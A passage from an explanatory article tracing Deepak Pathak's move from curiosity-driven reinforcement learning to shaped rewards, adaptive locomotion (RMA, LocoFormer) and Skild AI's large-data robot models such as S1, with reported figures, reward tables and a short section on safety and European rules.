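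The module estimates the eight extrinsics rather than the 17 original facts because several facts can have the same effect on movement, and the policy needs only enough information to choose a response. In simulated tests under conditions somewhat beyond the training range, RMA succeeded in 73.5% of trials, compared with 56.5% for a version that estimated the physical facts directly and 52.1% for RMA without its adaptation module. A policy with access to the true values succeeded in 76.2%, so the half-second of movement supplied most of the information the policy needed.

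The policy trained for 1.2 billion simulated steps, which took about 24 hours on a desktop computer with one graphics processor. At the robot's rate of 100 steps a second, that many steps would take nearly 140 days of continuous walking. Training the adaptation module took another three hours.

Kumar and colleagues then ran both networks, without further training, on an A1, a relatively cheap four-legged robot made by Unitree. It crossed sand, mud and tall grass without a failure. It succeeded in 70% of trials down the steps of a hiking trail, though it had not trained on stairs, and in 80% of trials across a pile of cement and a pile of pebbles. It carried up to 12 kg, its own weight, although it had trained with no more than 6 kg. The indoor figures are rough because they come from five trials per task. The robot had no camera, and it sometimes fell after sudden drops or when several legs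 were blocked.

### A reward with ten terms

RMA's policy did not learn to walk out of curiosity. It maximized a weighted sum of ten terms:

| Term | What it rewards or penalizes | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | Rewards forward speed, up to 0.35 m/s | 20 |
| Lateral movement and rotation | Penalizes drifting sideways and turning | 21 |
| Work | Penalizes energy spent at the joints | 0.002 |
| Ground impact | Penalizes sudden changes in force at the feet | 0.02 |
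| Smoothness | Penalizes sudden changes in joint torque | 0.001 |
| Action magnitude | Penalizes large commands | 0.07 |
| Joint speed | Penalizes fast joint movement | 0.002 |
| Orientation | Penalizes tilting | 1.5 |
| Z acceleration | Penalizes vertical movement of the body | 2.0 |
| Foot slip | Penalizes movement of a foot that is on the ground | 0.8 |

A robot that walks straight ahead at 0.35 metres per second earns 7 points from the forward term at each step, and going faster adds nothing. The other terms only subtract points. People chose every term, weight and limit. With the penalties at full strength from the start, the robot learned to stand still, because moving its joints lost more points than it gained. Kumar and colleagues avoided this by starting with very small penalties and increasing them on a schedule, which they also had to design.

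The curiosity programme had sought to avoid this manual work. In his faculty candidate talk at Carnegie Mellon, Pathak had listed walking among the things that curiosity-driven agents could learn without any rewards. About two years later, his own group's best walking robot used a shaped reward. Kumar and colleagues present the reward as natural, however, since animals also save energy and avoid hard impacts, and they used no recorded examples of walking or hand-written foot paths.

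Designing the ten terms was manageable because walking is one broad skill. The same terms apply on sand, on stairs and under a load, so the designers did the work once and got a robot that could walk almost anywhere. A simulator also provides exact speeds and forces, which makes the terms easy to calculate, and the finished robot doesn't need to calculate them. In a kitchen, opening a fridge and lifting a knife have different measures of success, so the designers would have to start again for each chore. For such tasks, LEXA and ALAN accepted a picture of the goal instead.

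RMA also bears on Pathak's original diagnosis because it showed that an agent trained on a fixed goal can still generalize to new environments. Its policy had the same goal for all 1.2 billion training steps, yet it worked on terrain that was not in its training because the training conditions varied so much. RMA did not address the failure to generalize to new tasks seen in the cheetah experiment, since its robot could only walk.

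### Curiosity and the task reward

By 2022, Pathak accepted that curiosity had to serve the task. He was commenting on *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2022), a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) study supervised by Pulkit Agrawal, Pathak's co-author on the 2017 paper. The study tested agents that maximized their game score plus a curiosity bonus based on random network distillation. Across 61 Atari games, the agent with the bonus beat the agent without it only 49% of the time. The bonus helped in games where points are rare, such as Montezuma's Revenge, and hurt in others, such as James Bond, where the agent could have learned from the score alone.

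In the games where Chen and colleagues tried several weights for the curiosity bonus, none gave a consistent improvement. Their method, EIPO, adjusts the weight during training. It seeks the highest combined reward, provided the policy earns as much task reward as the best policy trained on the task alone. Nobody knows that best score in advance, so EIPO trains a second policy on the task reward and uses it for comparison. EIPO gives the task reward more weight when the curious policy falls behind the second one, and less when it moves ahead.

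EIPO beat the agent without curiosity 65% of the time. The gains were less consistent in preliminary tests that used the Intrinsic Curiosity Module as the bonus. Chen and colleagues also describe intrinsic reward as a special case of reward shaping, because both add terms to a task reward that somebody then has to balance. On that view, curiosity had reduced the designer's work but not eliminated it, at least when there was a task reward.

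MIT CSAIL's *Ensuring AI works with the right dose of curiosity* quotes Pathak's response. He called intrinsic rewards like curiosity "fundamental to guiding agents to discover useful diverse behaviors", but said they should not make an agent worse at its given task. He also said it would be interesting to see how such methods scale from games to real robots. By this standard, success depends on how well the agent does its task, whereas some of his early experiments had given the agent no task.

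### From fixed goals to fixed models

Pathak's public explanation of why AI generalizes badly also changed in these years. In November 2020, he still blamed fixed goals and a lack of prior knowledge. In April 2021, when the company GoodAI funded his project on curiosity, he criticized training a model once on a fixed dataset and then testing it on situations it had not seen. He said models should instead "continually adapt" with little or no human supervision.

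In its announcement, GoodAI divides the problem into generalizing across tasks and across environments, and says the project would address both with agents that explore a simulated world out of curiosity. Kumar and colleagues published RMA three months later, and LEXA followed in October. Each system covered a different half of the problem.

Pathak also taught the two lines together. His syllabus for a summer school in July 2023 has just two items, curiosity-driven reinforcement learning and Rapid Motor Adaptation (RMA). In the course description, *Continually Improving Agents for Generalization in the Wild*, Pathak (2023) writes that a fundamental reason for poor generalization is that people train systems once and keep them "fixed at deployment". He no longer includes the fixed goal in his explanation. A fixed goal is a different fault from a fixed model. RMA's policy has a fixed goal but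 adjusts to the ground, while a curious agent can learn without a goal and still be unable to adjust once its training has stopped.

The course combines learning by watching people, practising through curiosity and adapting skills in real time. Curiosity is now one part of a larger system, and a robot no longer has to start exploring with no skills. Pathak wanted robots to get their first skills from videos of people, because the internet has plenty of those and almost no robot data. He still thought a robot would have to improve by practising on its own.

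## Large-scale data and one model for many robots, 2023–2026

In 2023 Pathak founded Skild AI with Abhinav Gupta, who co-wrote the 2019 paper on disagreement. By then Pathak had stopped blaming fixed goals for robots' failure to generalize, and he has since described robotics mainly as a field short of data.

### The shortage of robot data

Robots have no equivalent of the internet text that language models learn from, because a useful recording has to include the motor commands behind each movement as well as pictures of it. According to Skild AI's *Building the general-purpose robotic brain* (2025), a general model needs trillions of examples, and real-world collection cannot supply them in the near future. According to a footnote, recording 100 trillion attempts would take years even if everyone on Earth helped. Eight billion people would each have to record 12,500 attempts, which would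 take more than three years at ten a day. The company presents the need for trillions of examples as a lesson from a decade of research and doesn't derive the number.

Skild therefore first trains its model on simulation and videos of people, a stage called pre-training. It then adapts the model with a smaller amount of real data from the customer's task. In Skild AI's *Introducing S1*, a post from August 2026, the company compares four sources of data:

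| Source | Closeness to the robot | Diversity | Ease of collecting more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation (a person steers the robot) | High | Low | Low |
| Hand-held grippers used by people | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| First-person video | Low | High | High |
| Simulation | Moderate | Low | High |

Gupta explained the trade-offs in the NVIDIA AI Podcast's *One Brain, Any Robot* (2026). Video shows what people do but not how much force they use. A simulator can measure every force but never matches the real world exactly. He credited Pathak with the example that if watching were enough, everyone who watched the tennis player Roger Federer would play like him. The model therefore learns the general idea of a task from video, practises in simulation, and becomes precise with real data.

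In Journal du Net's *Skild AI construit un cerveau pour tous les robots* (2026), Pathak called the shortage of robot data a chicken-and-egg problem. Collecting the data requires deployed robots, but nobody can deploy robots that don't work, and making them work requires data. The sparse-reward problem that interested him in 2016 is similarly circular. His remedy then was curiosity, while at Skild it is to start from simulated practice and human experience.

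Pathak expects deployed robots to supply more of the data later. At a conference in December 2025, he argued that the first company to deploy robots will win because its robots will produce the data that improves the model (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Robots are really advancing because they're learning to think for themselves*). By September 2026, Skild's software was running on hundreds of robots at more than 60 companies, according to Popa (2026) in *Skild AI hit $100M in run-rate revenue selling robots a brain*.

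### Curiosity as a way to collect data

Skild AI's July 2025 post cites the 2017 curiosity paper among the team's "scalable real-world data collection strategies". That is an odd label for experiments done entirely in video games, though it fits the later work in play kitchens. Pathak had offered curiosity as an alternative to goals that people set, whereas Skild presents it as one way to gather data. Curiosity has a serious disadvantage for that purpose, because the robot explores in real time with a physical body. ALAN collected a few thousand time steps in its kitchens, while Gupta said on the NVIDIA AI Podcast that a simulator can produce trillions of examples in a day.

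Pathak still includes curiosity among his subjects. The abstract of his 2025 talk at Actuate, a conference for robotics developers, lists curiosity-driven exploration alongside sim-to-real transfer and training a single model for any robot. His 2026 speaker biography for the HumanX conference lists artificial curiosity among his contributions to AI. But on the NVIDIA podcast, he and Gupta described Skild's three stages of training, none of which used curiosity.

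### LocoFormer

Rapid Motor Adaptation let one kind of robot adjust to new ground, using half a second of recent movement. *LocoFormer* (Liu, Pathak and Agarwal, 2025) extended the approach to unfamiliar bodies. Its policy receives no description of the robot. It sends commands to the joints, senses the results and adjusts how the robot walks, while the network's weights stay fixed. This is in-context learning, in which a model handles something new by using examples or experience in its input.

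Liu and colleagues trained the policy on about 100,000 simulated robots with two or four legs, some of them on wheels. They varied the joints, masses and other properties, and copied no robot on the market. In each training episode, the policy could make several attempts with the same body and remember the earlier ones. One version of the network could draw on up to 18 seconds of experience. Training maximized the expected total reward over all the attempts:

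$$J=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{n=0}^{N}\gamma^{n}\,r_n\right]$$

Here $n$ counts time steps continuously across all attempts, $N$ is the final step, and $r_n$ is the reward at step $n$. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Because the sum covers every attempt, a policy can increase its total reward by using the first attempt to discover how the robot's body works, even if the robot falls. The objective can therefore reward exploration without a curiosity bonus.

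The reward is hand-designed, as it was for Rapid Motor Adaptation. The robot earns points for matching a commanded speed and rate of turning, and for staying up. It loses points for bouncing, tilting, straying from its normal height, accelerating its joints sharply and using torque. Other terms depend on the type of body, but none rewards curiosity.

Liu and colleagues tested the policy on simulated versions of ten real robots that it had not been trained on. A score of 1 means the robot covered the full distance to its goal.

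| Policy | Average score |
|---|---|
| LocoFormer, with no practice | 0.96 |
| LocoFormer, after 5 seconds of practice | 0.98 |
| A policy that knew the body's structure but had a short memory | 0.78 |
| A policy trained on the test robot itself | 0.99 |

Practice helped most with TRON1, a two-legged robot without ankle joints, whose score rose from 0.87 to 0.96. For physical robots, Liu and colleagues described individual cases but gave no success rates. When they locked one knee of a four-legged robot, it learned within two to three seconds to walk on the other three legs. Another robot, which they operated on two legs with no ankle motor, fell on its first attempt and walked stably on its third. Liu and colleagues also report that the policy sometimes adapts too slowly to a sudden disturbance, partly because each body's physical properties stayed fixed during each training episode.

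LocoFormer adds to the evidence that a policy with a fixed goal can generalize widely if its training is varied enough. People still had to design that variety, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that hand-crafting a range of training tasks may be difficult in other areas of robotics.

### S1 and the video prompt

LocoFormer has one task, but someone has to tell a household robot which of many tasks to do. S1, which Skild announced in August 2026, takes its instructions from a single video of a person doing the task. In one test, Skild's staff spent six minutes filming a person potting a plant, and S1 began the task on a robot five minutes later. S1 had not trained on plant potting, and its weights did not change.

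During pre-training, Skild AI trained S1 to predict a robot's actions from a demonstration of the same task. The demonstration was S1's only information about the task. It might show a different room, camera angle or kind of body, so copying its movements exactly would not work. Skild AI argues that S1 therefore had to learn what the demonstrator intended. The company describes no reward at this stage.

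To measure the benefit, Skild trained two kinds of model on between 1,000 and 100,000 hours of data. One received a demonstration of each task and the other a written instruction, but they were otherwise almost identical. Skild reports these success rates per step:

| Test | Demonstration | Written instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Seen tasks, after 1,000 hours of data | 43% | 53% |
| Unseen tasks, after 100,000 hours of data | 66% | 9% |

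With little data, written instructions worked better than demonstrations on tasks from the training set. Skild suggests that the model given demonstrations had overfitted to details of the videos. Demonstrations did better on those tasks as the data grew, and Popa gives S1's eventual success rate on them as 96%.

The 66% is the success rate for individual steps, not the chance that a robot finishes an unfamiliar task alone. When the robot failed a step, a person intervened so that Skild could grade the next one. If each step had an independent 66% chance of success and the robot never retried, it would complete a ten-step task only about 1.6% of the time. S1 often retries, so its completion rate could be much higher, but Skild gives no figure for whole tasks. Skild also chose the tasks.

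Skild then trained the instruction-following model further on the unseen tasks, using up to 2,000 teleoperated demonstrations. By interpolating between its measurements, the company estimated that this model needed about 380 demonstrations to match S1's performance with one. With 2,000, it reached 86%. A factory that repeats one job all year may therefore do better by collecting the larger dataset, while S1's advantage is greatest when the jobs keep changing.

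### What a demonstration leaves open

With S1, a person who wants a mug in the dishwasher can film the job instead of writing a reward. The film shows details that a one-point reward for "mug in rack" leaves out, such as how carefully the person avoids the plates. It also shows more than the goal pictures LEXA used, which showed only the result.

But the robot has to infer which details of a film matter. If the person uses the left hand and chooses the back row, for example, either choice could be important or incidental. Skild AI gives some encouraging examples. After a demonstration of someone filling a glass with juice, S1 found a nearly full glass and only topped it up. When it had no watering can, it watered a plant from a cup. After a demonstrator dropped an egg too early and made a mess, S1 did the same step with a controlled movement.

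Skild's tests only partly support its conclusion that S1 treats a demonstration as a goal rather than a path to copy. S1 performed well when Skild moved the objects or replaced them with similar ones. It did significantly worse when the new layout required it to use the opposite arm for half the actions, so it still depended on the demonstrated plan.

S1 was right to correct a mistake in the egg example, but it might also "correct" an unusual technique that the demonstrator had chosen on purpose. One video of a success is not enough to tell the two apart. A careful cook's video also doesn't show what the robot must never do, such as setting a towel on fire. S1 has no written reward to exploit when it follows a video, but it can still infer the person's goal incorrectly.

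### Soccer and the return of reward

Skild went back to reinforcement learning a month later. Skild AI's *Physical Self-Play* (2026) argues that training on human data limits a model to human ability, and that self-play could take it further. S1 played simulated soccer against recent versions of itself, so its opponents improved as it did. Its only objective was to score. Over 140 years of simulated play, it learned to dribble past defenders, shield the ball, tackle and get up after falling, though Skild had designed no rewards for these skills. The company then transferred the policy to a humanoid robot.

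The single objective applied only to self-play. Humanoids Daily's *Skild AI's S1 Learns Soccer Through More Than 140 Years* (2026) reports that S1 first practised dribbling and kicking in drills, each with its own reward and a human example to follow. Goals are a sparse reward, since a robot that cannot control the ball will almost never score one. The drills probably helped with this problem, which Pathak had once used curiosity to address.

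Soccer also suits self-play unusually well. A simulator can detect a goal exactly, and a player always has an opponent at about its own level. Loading a dishwasher involves no opponent, and success is harder to measure automatically because it depends on whether someone would be happy with the result. Skild says it is extending the method to everyday tasks, but Humanoids Daily notes that the soccer result does not show that the method improves performance on commercial tasks.

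### Human video or curiosity

On the podcast TalkRL, Jeff Clune, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, described a similar choice between human data and exploration. His team at OpenAI wanted an agent to make a diamond pickaxe in Minecraft, which takes a person more than 20 minutes and about 24,000 actions. An agent that acts at random will never do it. Clune, who had worked on exploration methods, considered developing better ones or using intrinsic motivation. His team instead trained the agent on about eight years of YouTube footage of people playing.

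The footage did not include the players' key presses and mouse movements. Clune's team paid people to play while software recorded their actions, then trained an inverse model to infer each action from the frames before and after it. This model labelled the YouTube footage, and the agent learned to imitate the players. The team used reinforcement learning only after this stage, to teach the agent to make the pickaxe. Clune thought that without imitation, the agent would probably have failed even with "a planet sized computer". Pathak had also used an inverse model, in 2017, but to choose what an agent should be curious about rather than to help it learn from people.

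The 2026 robot experiment by Tinker and colleagues is evidence that curiosity can still help. OIST reports that the benefit was clearest on complex tasks such as pushing, where a robot had to identify an object by shape and colour, move to it and push it in the right direction.

These results are compatible. OIST's chart does not show whether curiosity would add anything for a robot that had already learned from human video. Clune's argument is strongest where people have recorded a lot of relevant behaviour, as they have for Minecraft and cooking. It is weaker for a search-and-rescue robot in a collapsed building, because the robot may have no good example to imitate.

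### Safety and the European rules

Skild's founders discuss safety mainly as part of testing before deployment. On the NVIDIA AI Podcast, Gupta said the company first tests how accurately and quickly a robot does its task, then changes the conditions, for example by leaving a box in the way or turning off the lights. It also adds guardrails for failures. If someone cuts the camera cable, the robot should stop, or at least stay within set boundaries. Gupta called safety a big issue for home robots because one could fall near a child. Neither founder specified limits on force.

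According to Lichtenberg, Pathak and an investor in Skild also cited safety as a reason to use robots at the December 2025 conference, because robots could take over dangerous jobs. Pathak did not offer a view in either discussion on alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what people actually want.

Europe's Machinery Regulation takes effect on 20 January 2027. Popa reports that it will cover machines with "self-evolving behaviour" for the first time. Popa treats a model that performs tasks absent from its training data as a central case. The phrase better describes the robots Pathak wanted in 2023, which would keep improving through their own practice. S1 is a less obvious fit, because its weights stay the same when someone shows it a new task.
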